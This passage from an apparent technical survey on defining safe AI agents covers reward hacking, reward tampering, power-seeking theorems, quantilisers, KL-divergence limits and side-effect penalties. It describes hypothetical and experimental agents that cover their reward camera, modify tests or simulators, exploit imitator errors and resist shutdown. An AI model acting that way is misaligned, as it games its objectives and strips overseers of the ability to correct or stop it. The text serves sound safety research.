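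$$G^* \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions have moved from the trusted policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and the stated value rises by one standard deviation. With χ² = 1, the intended value rises by at least half a standard deviation. With χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the intended value may have fallen. If the new policy does something that the trusted policy never does, the theorem doesn't apply at all.

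The designers cannot calculate r exactly because they lack the intended reward. The threshold also misses some cases. In the earlier example of the robot and the camera, covering the lens had a value of 0.48 on the intended objective because the owners eventually moved the camera. If the trusted policy were a careless cleaner with a value of 0.40, covering the lens would not count as reward hacking.

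Neither definition specifies how much optimisation is too much. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They add that training errors would keep a system from satisfying even a perfect objective exactly. They think the stated and intended objectives will plausibly come to oppose each other by default under strong optimisation, because the conditions for a better result are narrow. They don't prove this judgement about which conditions hold in practice.

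### When is reward hacking a catastrophe?

Most known cases of reward hacking have done little harm, and designers can usually patch the reward once they see the problem. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) looked for conditions under which reward hacking would be disastrous. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes and an agent that knows its environment perfectly.

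One definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy that anyone could choose without information about the environment or the intended objective. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is the value the designers would get if a highly capable agent maximised the best objective anyone could write without that information. Such an agent might rearrange the world in pursuit of something arbitrary, so the second baseline can be far below the first. A catastrophe is any expected result below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two baselines.

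To avoid catastrophe, the stated objective has to carry a certain amount of information about the intended one. In bits, this amount is at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\Big\|\, \bar V+\frac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right)$$

where $\bar V$ is the second baseline and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the results behind it. D is the relative entropy, a measure of how different two probabilities are. To find p, take each possible outcome and ask how likely a capable agent is to bring it about if it tries, averaging over the environments it might face. The highest of these probabilities is p. It appears in the formula because a list of good outcomes is useless if none of them can be reached, and when p is small the designers need a very long list of alternatives.

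The minimum size of the objective depends heavily on the inputs. With invented values of 0.5 for the threshold, 0.01 for $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ and one in a billion for p, D is about 2.3 bits and the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is smaller than many film files. Marklund and colleagues assume much larger figures. They treat an outcome as an entire course of future observations, guess that specifying one might take terabytes, and suppose that the designers would need millions or billions of such outcomes. The theorem is sound, but the claim that the task is hopeless depends on these guesses.

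The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. One is that the intended value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so learning that a blackout in one city is bad would tell the agent nothing about whether a blackout in the next is bad. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. The theorem also assumes that the designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, so it doesn't cover a machine that keeps asking them what they want.

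An agent can become more dangerous as it becomes more competent. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages the software of an electricity grid. If it made random changes, they would probably never get past review. A very capable agent told to reduce outages might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, and loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them. It might then modify the simulator that runs its tests so that it keeps passing them. Marklund and colleagues compare this to recent reports of AI agents that improved their benchmark scores by modifying unit tests, which check whether parts of a program work.

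### Reward tampering

Modifying the simulator is reward tampering, because it interferes with the process that produces the score. Some researchers call this wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a separate kind of reward hacking because it needs a different remedy. A better reward function won't help if the agent can change the measurement, so designers have to keep the agent from controlling its reward signal. Skalse and colleagues think the boundary is less clear, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if its effects show up in the state of the environment.

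Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with its reward. In an interview for Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment that assumes away the problem of saying what people want. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

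The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. Either the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. Both hypotheses fit the data perfectly, because the two numbers have always matched so far.

The argument's first premise is that an advanced agent will form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen's reason is that an agent doing useful work in the world keeps facing new tasks. For example, an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games will do badly unless it quickly works out what earns points in each.

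Critics reply that having a hypothesis about reward doesn't mean wanting reward. A monk may know that a drug would feel better than meditation and still refuse it. Training might likewise produce an agent that has some other goal and protects it. Cohen answers that the agent's deeper motives don't matter if it keeps revising its idea of success to fit the rewards it sees and then pursues success. The critics' objection is a good one for trained systems, whose inner objectives may differ from their rewards, but it doesn't apply to AIXI, which is defined to maximise reward directly.

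Cohen also assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, and so sees the value of testing its hypotheses. Suppose it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of one in ten, and that if the hypothesis is true, acting on it would earn an extra 0.2 in each of the next 1,000 steps. A test that sacrifices at most one step's reward then has an expected benefit of 20. If the probability were one in a billion and the agent cared only about the next five rewards, the expected benefit would be at most five billionths, and the test wouldn't be worthwhile. Cohen has designed an agent that doesn't plan this way, so the assumption need not hold, but he thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would make it true.

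The camera hypothesis must therefore not start out far less plausible than the box hypothesis. Cohen grants that it would for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is much simpler than a theory about a planet on which a computer simulates a chess game. For an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers, the extra complexity is small. For AIXI, the relative plausibility of the two hypotheses depends on the reference machine, since Leike and Hutter showed that a peculiar choice of machine can make almost any hypothesis dominate.

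An interviewer suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. The agent could still fit this data with the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees unless somebody has marked it as invalid. Cohen thought that enough complications like this might eventually make the camera hypothesis too complex to consider, and he wanted people to investigate this.

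If tests take little effort, which is another premise, the agent will run one. It could put a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The result is certain, because the reward does come through the camera. From then on, the agent tries to keep a high number in front of the camera.

An agent rewarded according to the number its camera reads could put a sheet of paper showing a higher number in front of the camera, but this would not satisfy it for long. The owners would take the paper away or switch the agent off, and even without owners something might one day hit the camera. The agent would always prefer a one-in-ten-million chance of failure to a one-in-a-million chance, however much this harmed everyone else. An interviewer objected that rewriting its own memory would be easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that setting a memory cell to the maximum today would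 not help if somebody shut the agent down tomorrow, so the agent would still need protection. The University of Oxford summarised the conclusion as a contest for energy that the agent would win, leaving people none for growing food.

This last part also assumes that lasting control of the reward is physically possible, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat less capable opponents if winning is possible. These two premises are less secure than the others, because a real agent might be able to cover the camera but not to defeat everyone who wants to uncover it. The argument up to the sheet of paper needs neither premise, and a definition should rule out even a covered camera.

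Agents far less intelligent than this argument assumes can also tamper with their reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained small agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a reward that works like hunger and has a provable limit on its total. In both tasks the agents learned to wirehead this signal. Limiting the reward therefore didn't prevent tampering, but a modest penalty for resetting the signal made the agents return to the task. Other designs try to remove the incentive to tamper, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) analyses them with causal diagrams.

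### Instrumental goals

An agent that doesn't care about its reward signal may still want to control it. If changes to the signal could change the agent's goals, it may want to prevent those changes, whatever its goals are. Control of the signal is then an instrumental goal, something an agent seeks because it helps with many different final goals, as money, energy and survival do.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2015) divides the universe into regions. An agent moves resources between regions and maximises the sum of the values it assigns to the regions. In the paper's simplest example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent values the 1s. It can destroy a 1 anywhere to gain a unit of energy, and use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1 anywhere else. Suppose people live in a region with ten 1s that the agent values at 0.3 each, and another region has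 ten 0s that it would value at 1 each if they were 1s. The agent destroys the ten 1s in the human region, losing 3, and uses the energy to create ten 1s in the other region, gaining 10.

The general theorem covers agents that care about a region up to some limit c, meaning that the difference between its best and worst states is worth c to them. If such an agent can extract resources from the region without using up more than it gets, and would gain more than c by using them elsewhere, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.

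Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, don't assume anything about what the agent values. They define the power of a state s as the average, over many possible reward functions R, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbf{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the highest discounted total reward obtainable from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front turns the rest into an average per step.

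In a toy version, a robot can switch off for good or enter a room with two corners, where it can stay or cross to the other corner at each step. The off state and the two corners get rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 in random order. The off state has a power of 0.5, the average of the three rewards. Each corner has a power of 0.83, the average of the higher of the two corners' rewards. Switching off is the best choice in only two of the six possible orders. If the room had 99 corners and all the rewards were different, switching off would be best only one time in a hundred.

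Turner and colleagues proved that if one state offers a copy of all the options that another does, then for any beliefs about the reward function, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first state as favour the second. An agent that has been switched off has only one option, so most rearrangements favour staying on. They also conjectured that agents that plan far ahead will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

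Thorstad finds this far too weak to support predictions of disaster. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he points out that those predictions require agents that pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, while the theorems are about keeping options open or trading one region against another. Similarly, a person who finds money useful may still refuse to rob a bank. The theorems also assume almost nothing about the designers. In the example with the bits, people choose how much the agent values each region, and if they gave the human region a weight of 2, the agent would move resources into it.

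His best objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it counts sheep. In the toy version, with 99 such states and two corners, entering Dreamland would be the best choice in 99 cases out of 101. A capable agent might see that counting sheep is much the same as being switched off, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents do. Otherwise, designers can make the agent harmless by adding more Dreamland states.

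This is a convincing objection to treating the theorems as forecasts, because the share of rearranged reward functions that favour survival is not the probability that engineers will choose one of them. But a definition of a safe machine must exclude harmful power-seeking for every objective that the machine's designers might plausibly write down, so a single plausible counterexample is enough to show that the definition fails.

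Thorstad also objects that the theorems describe a "wise fool", clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to moral reasons. Real systems may not be like this, but AIXI is, since it combines unlimited intelligence with whatever objective someone gives it. It could predict people's moral judgements perfectly and use the predictions only to get more reward. Designers would certainly try to give the human region a large weight, but they would first have to put human welfare into a formula, and the stated objective could again differ from the intended one.

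### Exploration that cannot be undone

Even a machine with a perfect objective could cause a disaster while it is learning. A natural way to define competence is to require that the agent eventually does as well as possible wherever it is. Formally, a policy π is asymptotically optimal if, for every computable environment ν,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\ \to\ 0 \quad\text{with probability 1}$$

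where $h_{<t}$ is the history before step t and $V^*_\nu$ is the best value that any policy could achieve from there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that such an agent must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, provided that even the best policy in its true environment stays some way below the maximum reward.

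Suppose a cleaning robot often stands at the top of the stairs but, after some date, never drives off the edge. Suppose also that there is a second world, identical except that driving off the edge after that date brings the maximum reward forever. Because the robot never does so, it sees the same things in both worlds and behaves the same way. In the second world, it misses the maximum reward every time it stands there, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal robot must therefore drive off the edge at some point. A similar argument shows that it must keep going to the top of the stairs, and repeating the argument one action at a time shows that it must try every finite sequence of actions.

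The robot will eventually carry out any sequence of actions that would destroy it or other things, unless something incapacitates it first. A better objective won't prevent this, because the robot can't rule out that a disastrous action would serve its objective until it has tried the action.

The theorem doesn't apply to every capable agent. AIXI, for example, explores only when it expects to benefit, and with the prior that Leike and Hutter constructed, it would stay in one place forever. Where some mistakes are permanent, a definition has to require less than eventually optimal behaviour in every environment. It might require only that the agent do about as well as a human mentor, who already knows about such dangers.

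### A checklist

A satisfactory definition should have good answers to these questions:

1. How well does the machine perform, and compared with what?
2. Does the guarantee concern the intended objective or only the stated one? If the two may differ, how far, and in which situations?
3. Can the machine gain anything by interfering with its reward, its sensors or the people who judge its work? It is better to remove the gain than to make tampering difficult, because a more capable machine may overcome the difficulty.
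4. Can it gain by acquiring resources, escaping restrictions or preventing people from correcting it or switching it off?
5. Does the guarantee hold from the first step, including while the machine is learning, or only in the long run? How many irreversible mistakes does it allow?
6. Does the machine stay safe as it gets better at optimising?
7. What do people have to supply, such as a trusted policy, a prior or a list of possible worlds that includes the real one? Could they supply it, and would they notice if it were wrong?
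8. Could a programmer write the machine's program, given an infinitely fast computer and nothing else?

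## Is it enough to limit how hard the machine optimises?

The robot in the running example covers its camera because no other plan scores as high. Satisficing, the simplest way to make a machine look for good plans without insisting on the best one, does not rule this out. A satisficing machine accepts any plan whose expected score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the robot might clean the floor, which scores 0.80. But it might also cover the camera and block the way to it, which scores 0.95, and nothing in the definition favours cleaning. It might even build a second robot that maximises the score, because that is an effective way to pass the threshold.

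Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a more careful proposal in 2016. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), her quantiliser behaves like a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

### Choosing at random from the best of what people do

A quantiliser needs a trusted policy. Let γ(a) be the probability that this policy, such as a careful human's behaviour, takes action a. The quantiliser ranks the actions by their expected score on the stated objective and keeps the best ones until their probabilities under γ add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to γ:

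$$Q(a)=\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\ \text{ for actions in the best fraction } q, \qquad Q(a)=0\ \text{ for the rest}$$

An action that falls across the boundary gets only the remaining probability. With q = 0.1, the machine acts as the human does on the best tenth of occasions, as judged by the stated objective. With q = 1 it imitates the human, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring action that the human might take.

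Under this rule no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the stated objective overlooks, and assume only that c is never negative. Then

$$\mathbf{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbf{E}_\gamma[c]$$

The quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/q times the trusted policy's. The designers don't need to know the cost function c, so they get a guarantee about the intended objective without writing it down.

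Suppose that a human cleaner covers the camera on one occasion in a thousand, and that this does 1,000 units of harm while every other action does none. The expected harm from the cleaner is 1 unit. Covering the camera has the highest score, so it is among the best tenth of actions, and a quantiliser with q = 0.1 does it with probability 0.01. The expected harm is then 10 units, which equals the limit. A maximiser covers the camera every time and does 1,000 units of harm. So does a quantiliser with q = 0.001, because covering the camera then fills the whole fraction from which it samples. The designers therefore have to keep q well above the probability of the disasters they fear.

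Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee scores higher. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does, all the hidden cost might lie in that one action, and the rule would exceed the limit. So a rule that stays within the limit for every possible cost can give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. It scores highest by giving the best actions as much probability as this allows, which is what a quantiliser does. A quantiliser is also less likely than a satisficer to build a maximiser to do its job, as long as the human cleaner would hardly ever build one.

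Limiting optimisation can make useful results as unlikely as disasters. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers a machine that samples once from the behaviour of good people. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are rare under the trusted policy. If a person would write down a correct solution one time in a million, a quantiliser needs a q of about a millionth to find it reliably, and its expected harm may then be a million times the person's.

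Such a small q is also hard to reach in practice. One approximation draws N samples from the trusted policy and takes the one with the highest score, so no action becomes more than N times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. This is easy with ten samples but takes a lot of compute with a million. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, one participant said that how to train a quantiliser is "an open problem", and LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as "more of a theoretical tool" than a buildable design.

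### Where the guarantee runs out

The calculation above concerns a single choice. Suppose instead that covering the camera takes ten small steps, such as finding a photograph and moving a ladder, and that the cleaner has a one in ten chance of continuing at each step. The cleaner then completes the sequence once in ten billion attempts on average. A robot that quantilises each step separately with q = 0.1 can take every step with certainty. Quantilising limits each step to ten times the cleaner's probability, but it still lets the whole sequence become ten billion times as likely.

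The robot could instead quantilise once, over complete plans for its whole working life. This restores the original limit but makes the robot barely better than the cleaner. If each day's score varies independently, the best tenth of plans for 10,000 days average less than 0.02 standard deviations per day above the cleaner's normal performance, compared with about 1.75 for a robot that quantilises each day separately. Separate choices are safe when hidden costs add up from one choice to the next, and in small, fully known environments where this holds, the best policy can be computed efficiently. It doesn't hold for the robot with the ladder, because the harm comes from the combination of steps.

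The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted policy is. If the cleaner has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could have a chance of up to 50%. MIRI adds that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have extremely good or bad results. A trip to the shops may do great good or great harm through a long chain of unforeseeable consequences. For people, these possibilities may roughly cancel out, but a quantiliser may make the harmful trips ten times as likely without doing the same for the beneficial ones.

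In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) worked out when quantilising is the right choice. He writes the intended objective as the stated score U plus a hidden remainder I, and assumes that I averages at least −k under the trusted policy. In other words, people may leave things out of the objective, but they mostly get those things right when they demonstrate the task.

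If actions can be much worse than they look but never better, so that I is at most 0, a quantiliser has the best guarantee available. Its expected result on the intended objective is at least

$$\mathbf{E}_Q[U]-\frac{k}{q}$$

Suppose k = 1 and the cleaner's actions average 50 on the stated score, with the best tenth averaging 70 and the best hundredth averaging 80. The guaranteed results are 49 for imitation, 60 for q = 0.1 and −20 for q = 0.01, so quantilising helps here only at a moderate strength.

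The answer changes under other assumptions. If actions can be far better than they look but only slightly worse, the best guarantee comes from either maximising or imitating. If they can be far better or far worse than they look, only pure imitation has any guarantee. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey places fully general, autonomous machines in this last category, because their actions could bring astronomical benefits or harms. He is more hopeful about limited tasks where a modest improvement on human performance is enough, and where the written objective and the demonstrations together cover everything important. The camera robot's task is plausibly of this kind, but running a company probably isn't.

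### How quantilisers did in tests

Carey also tested quantilisers on three computer games, for the 2019 Safe Machine Learning (SafeML) workshop. Each game had a misleading stated objective and a separate measure of what the designer wanted. He collected human demonstrations, ranging from 380 for pinball to 3,835 for Hopper, a game with a simulated hopping robot. For each game he compared a network that imitated all the demonstrations, several quantilisers that imitated only the highest-scoring ones, and an agent trained to maximise the stated objective.

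| Game | Stated objective | What the maximiser did | Quantilisers compared with imitation, on the intended objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Be far to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Lean forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better with q = 0.01, about the same with larger q |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers indefinitely | Somewhat worse |

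On the intended objective, the quantilisers beat the maximiser in all three games. This is a fairly easy test when the games' objectives are so misleading, and plain imitation also beat the maximiser. The case for quantilising depends on doing better than imitation, which the quantilisers clearly did only in Hopper. This is odd because only pinball meets the conditions of the theorem, since its hidden remainder can only be a penalty for trapping the ball. Part of the explanation may be that the networks only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

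A trusted policy need not come from people. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states, for example because it has tampered with the sensor. The agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If the observed reward is correct in most of those states, most of the reward is real. In a game with many ways to win, the agent might need to give up only about 20% of the observed reward to have many states to choose from. It might have to give up far more if tampering produces a much higher observed reward than doing the task properly, because the threshold must be low enough to include states where the observed reward is correct. The method also relies on tampered states being rare, which nobody can simply assume about a machine that is good at finding new ways to tamper.

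### Penalising departures from a trusted policy

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning have commonly used a softer limit. They let the model pursue reward but subtract a penalty for diverging from a trusted policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\gamma)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\gamma(a)}$$

where π is the agent's policy. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If the cleaner covers the camera with probability 0.001, a robot that always covers it has a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the cleaner would never cover it, any chance that the robot does so makes the divergence infinite.

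This is stricter than some alternatives. Designers might instead limit the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.1, a robot could cover the camera a tenth of the time even if the cleaner never would. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under a limit of this kind, only actions that are optimal for the stated objective become more likely. The limit was meant to discourage those actions.

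A KL limit is still looser than a quantiliser. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 never diverges by more than ln 10, or 2.3 nats. But KL is an average, so an agent limited to 2.3 nats can use all of that divergence on one action. In the earlier example, it could cover the camera about 43% of the time, for an expected cost of about 430 instead of 10.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows the exact probabilities with which people act, so developers train a model to predict human behaviour and measure divergence from the model. A good predictor may assign a sizeable probability to something people would never do, though it rarely assigns a very low probability to something they do. Suppose that the cleaner never covers the camera, that the model gives this a probability of 1%, and that the robot copies the model exactly. The robot's divergence from the model is zero and the cleaner's is only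 0.01 nats, but the robot's divergence from the cleaner is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues showed how a capable agent could exploit this gap. They consider an ideal imitator ξ, which uses the universal prior to weigh every computable hypothesis about how the humans behave and updates the weights on what it sees. Let U be the agent's utility function, E a type of event that has never happened before but happens now, and v any target below the best value attainable. Some policy then achieves more than v with a divergence from the imitator, over the agent's whole remaining life, of at most

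$$K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi_h)+d\ \text{ bits}$$

K is the length of the shortest program, as before, and d is a small constant. The third term is the complexity of the product of the target and $\xi_h$, which the agent's search needs. Here $\xi_h$ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. Choosing a convenient target can keep this term small, though sometimes that means aiming a little lower.

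A robot in a town where it has never snowed illustrates the proof. Its imitator has watched a human cleaner for ten years. One hypothesis is that the cleaner always cleans. Another is that the cleaner cleans until the first snowfall and then does whatever maximises the camera's reward. The second hypothesis is a longer program, because it has to describe snow, the reward and a method of planning. If it is 100 bits longer, its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times that of the first.

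Ten more years without snow do not change this ratio, because both hypotheses predict the same behaviour. When snow finally falls, the robot covers the camera and incurs a penalty of at most 100 bits, or about 69 nats. The imitator then updates on this behaviour, which only the second hypothesis predicted, and assigns a high probability to more of it. The robot can therefore keep the camera covered for the rest of its life with almost no further penalty.

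The designers could set a lifetime budget below 69 nats, but this would also leave little room for useful departures from human behaviour. More training data hardly helps. It can help only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complex, and Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to the difficulty developers of self-driving cars have had with road conditions missing from even enormous datasets.

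The argument relies on simple behaviour being easy to imitate. Cohen and colleagues tested this in a real model by having the language model Mixtral play a student while an agent played the teacher. Mixtral also served as the imitator. The agent earned more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. It had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

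With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and the agent's silence leaves room for many replies. The agent used many of its nats on the first few silences. After those, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used few more. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

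A divergence of 10 nats is roughly enough to make an event certain when its original probability was one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". Mixtral therefore probably overestimated how often people behave this way, and the agent exploited the error. In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, the silences were at least as frequent, so a small divergence per token gives little reassurance.

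The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the agent was too weak to wait for an unprecedented event and then switch to a new plan. The theorem also relies on reward-maximising plans having short descriptions, but silence is simple for other reasons. Still, the results show that a fairly tight KL budget can allow behaviour that people would almost never demonstrate.

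Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of the most probable hypotheses about the humans and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose it keeps three:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep left | 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sweep right | 0.40 | 0.499 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
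| Cover the camera | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is the probability of asking a human for help. If the set contains the true hypothesis, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real human does. Any KL budget is then at least as strict as it would be if the designers could measure divergence from the human directly. In this example, a robot with a finite budget can never cover the camera.

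The true hypothesis stays in the set with high probability if the set is large enough, and the requests for help become rare over time. But the true hypothesis about a person may start with a very small weight, and a set large enough to include it may contain so many others that the robot asks for help constantly at first. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator with reasonable computing power. Cohen and colleagues also accept that the method gives up some performance, and aim for results that are "decently-superhuman" without being catastrophic.

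### Limiting side effects

A robot without a human to copy might still avoid doing much damage if its designers penalised it for large effects on the world, but they would have to define "large". Pressing one button may matter far more than sweeping a floor, even though sweeping moves millions of dust particles.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, measures effects by what they do to the agent's own abilities. His method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a list of N auxiliary tasks that it never has to carry out. In one simple form, the agent's reward for action a in state s becomes

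$$R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\bigr|$$

where R is the ordinary reward, $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do at auxiliary task i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the robot knocked over a vase, it would save time worth 0.1, but the broken glass would lower its ability at three auxiliary tasks by 0.6, 0.3 and 0. With λ = 1 the penalty is the average of these changes, 0.3, which is more than 0.1, so the robot goes around the vase. The penalty also applies to gains in ability. If blocking the way to the camera meant nobody could ever interrupt the robot, it might become better at all three tasks, which would increase the penalty. The method might therefore reduce power-seeking as well as careless damage.

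The reasoning is that designers often correct an objective after seeing what goes wrong, which is too late if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. A robot that stays able to do many different things can probably still do what its designers really wanted. Turner also models this as a game in which the human reveals the true objective only after a delay, and the machine does best by preparing for a range of plausible objectives.

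In small grid worlds, agents with this penalty completed their tasks while avoiding irreversible damage, even when Turner generated the auxiliary tasks at random. In larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die according to fixed rules, the penalty reduced side effects without hurting performance on the main task. The success of random tasks is encouraging because designers who use them don't need to know in advance what is valuable.

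The penalty misses many harms because it counts only changes to the agent's own abilities. A cleaning robot that reads its owners' letters aloud to the neighbours, for example, can still sweep as well as before, so it isn't penalised. The robot could also build a second machine that pursues the main reward while keeping the robot's abilities at the level they would otherwise have had. The second machine might do enormous damage without any penalty to the first. The penalty also compares each action with doing nothing, which is unhelpful for a self-driving car on a motorway, where doing nothing causes a crash. Turner himself writes that he has no approach that "reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power". Even if a machine stays able to pursue a corrected objective, this helps only if it lets people make the correction.

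### Aiming for enough

Aspiration-based designs do away with maximisation altogether. In a series of LessWrong posts from April 2024, their proponents suggest giving a machine a target range for its expected result, such as 70 to 80 clean days out of the next 100.

To hit such a target, the machine needs figures for the lowest and highest expected results it could reach from each situation. If one plan would give 60 clean days and another 100, choosing the second with probability one quarter and the first otherwise gives an expected 70. After each step, the machine sets a new target that is achievable from its new situation, chosen so that the targets average out to the original one. A machine with this kind of goal gains nothing from reducing a one-in-a-million risk of failure to one in ten million. Such reductions were the motive for seizing control in Cohen's argument about reward tampering.

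But the machine could still lock its owners out and then clean on exactly 75 days. The proponents accept this. They also object to picking at random among plans that are good enough, as a simple quantiliser might, because dangerous plans may not be rare enough for a random choice to avoid them. They would instead choose among the plans that meet a modest target by using explicit safety criteria, such as how much power the machine would gain. A measure like Turner's is one candidate, but it has the same loopholes.

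Critics reply that the main problem is conflict between goals. A machine with the goal of making only a few trillion paperclips might still fight anyone who threatened to switch it off before it finished. The proponents agree that modest targets don't solve this, and want the machine to refuse tasks that would interfere with other people's goals. To do that, the machine must recognise such conflicts, and a target range doesn't help it recognise them.

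Turner has argued that no scheme based on expected utility, however clever, escapes the tendency to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the earlier theorem about optimal policies to many other ways of making decisions. In the paper's example, Pac-Man can be killed by a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. As with the robot that could switch off or enter a room with two corners, most orderings of the three outcomes' utilities lead a maximiser to survive.

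The maximising turns out to be inessential. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, here death and survival, and let p be the probability that a decision rule chooses an outcome in each set, given some setting θ such as a utility function. Suppose that whenever a setting favours A, there are n ways to rearrange it so that it favours B, and that different starting points never lead to the same result. Then among all the rearrangements θ′ of any setting,

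$$\#\{\theta' : p(B\mid\theta')>p(A\mid\theta')\}\ \ge\ n\cdot\#\{\theta' : p(B\mid\theta')<p(A\mid\theta')\}$$

In the example n is 2, because one can swap the utility of death with that of the cherry or the apple. Turner and Tadepalli call rules with this property retargetable. The result covers satisficers, quantilisers that draw evenly from all plans, and any other rule whose choice depends only on the options' expected utilities.

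The proponents of aspiration-based designs were unconvinced by Turner's broader claim. They had seen no formal proof of it and suspected that it tacitly assumes a machine that chooses uniformly at random among acceptable plans. That suspicion seems wrong, since Turner and Tadepalli's general result needs no such assumption. The proponents' better reply is that their machine does not decide by expected utility alone. Rearranging the utilities does not change the machine's safety criteria, so the same plans may still meet them.

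Turner and Tadepalli's result does not apply to a quantiliser based on human behaviour, for a similar reason. If people would seize power with probability 0.001, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 does so with probability at most 0.01, whatever its utility function, so rearranging its utilities cannot make seizing power the more likely choice. Like the earlier theorems that Thorstad criticised, the result is more useful for testing definitions than for forecasting. A design that is safe for most objectives needs something besides expected utility, and its safety depends on how good that addition is. Turner and Tadepalli expect useful general machines to be retargetable because people want to direct them to many different tasks, so the addition also makes a machine less useful.

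## Can its incentives be confined to one task and one room?

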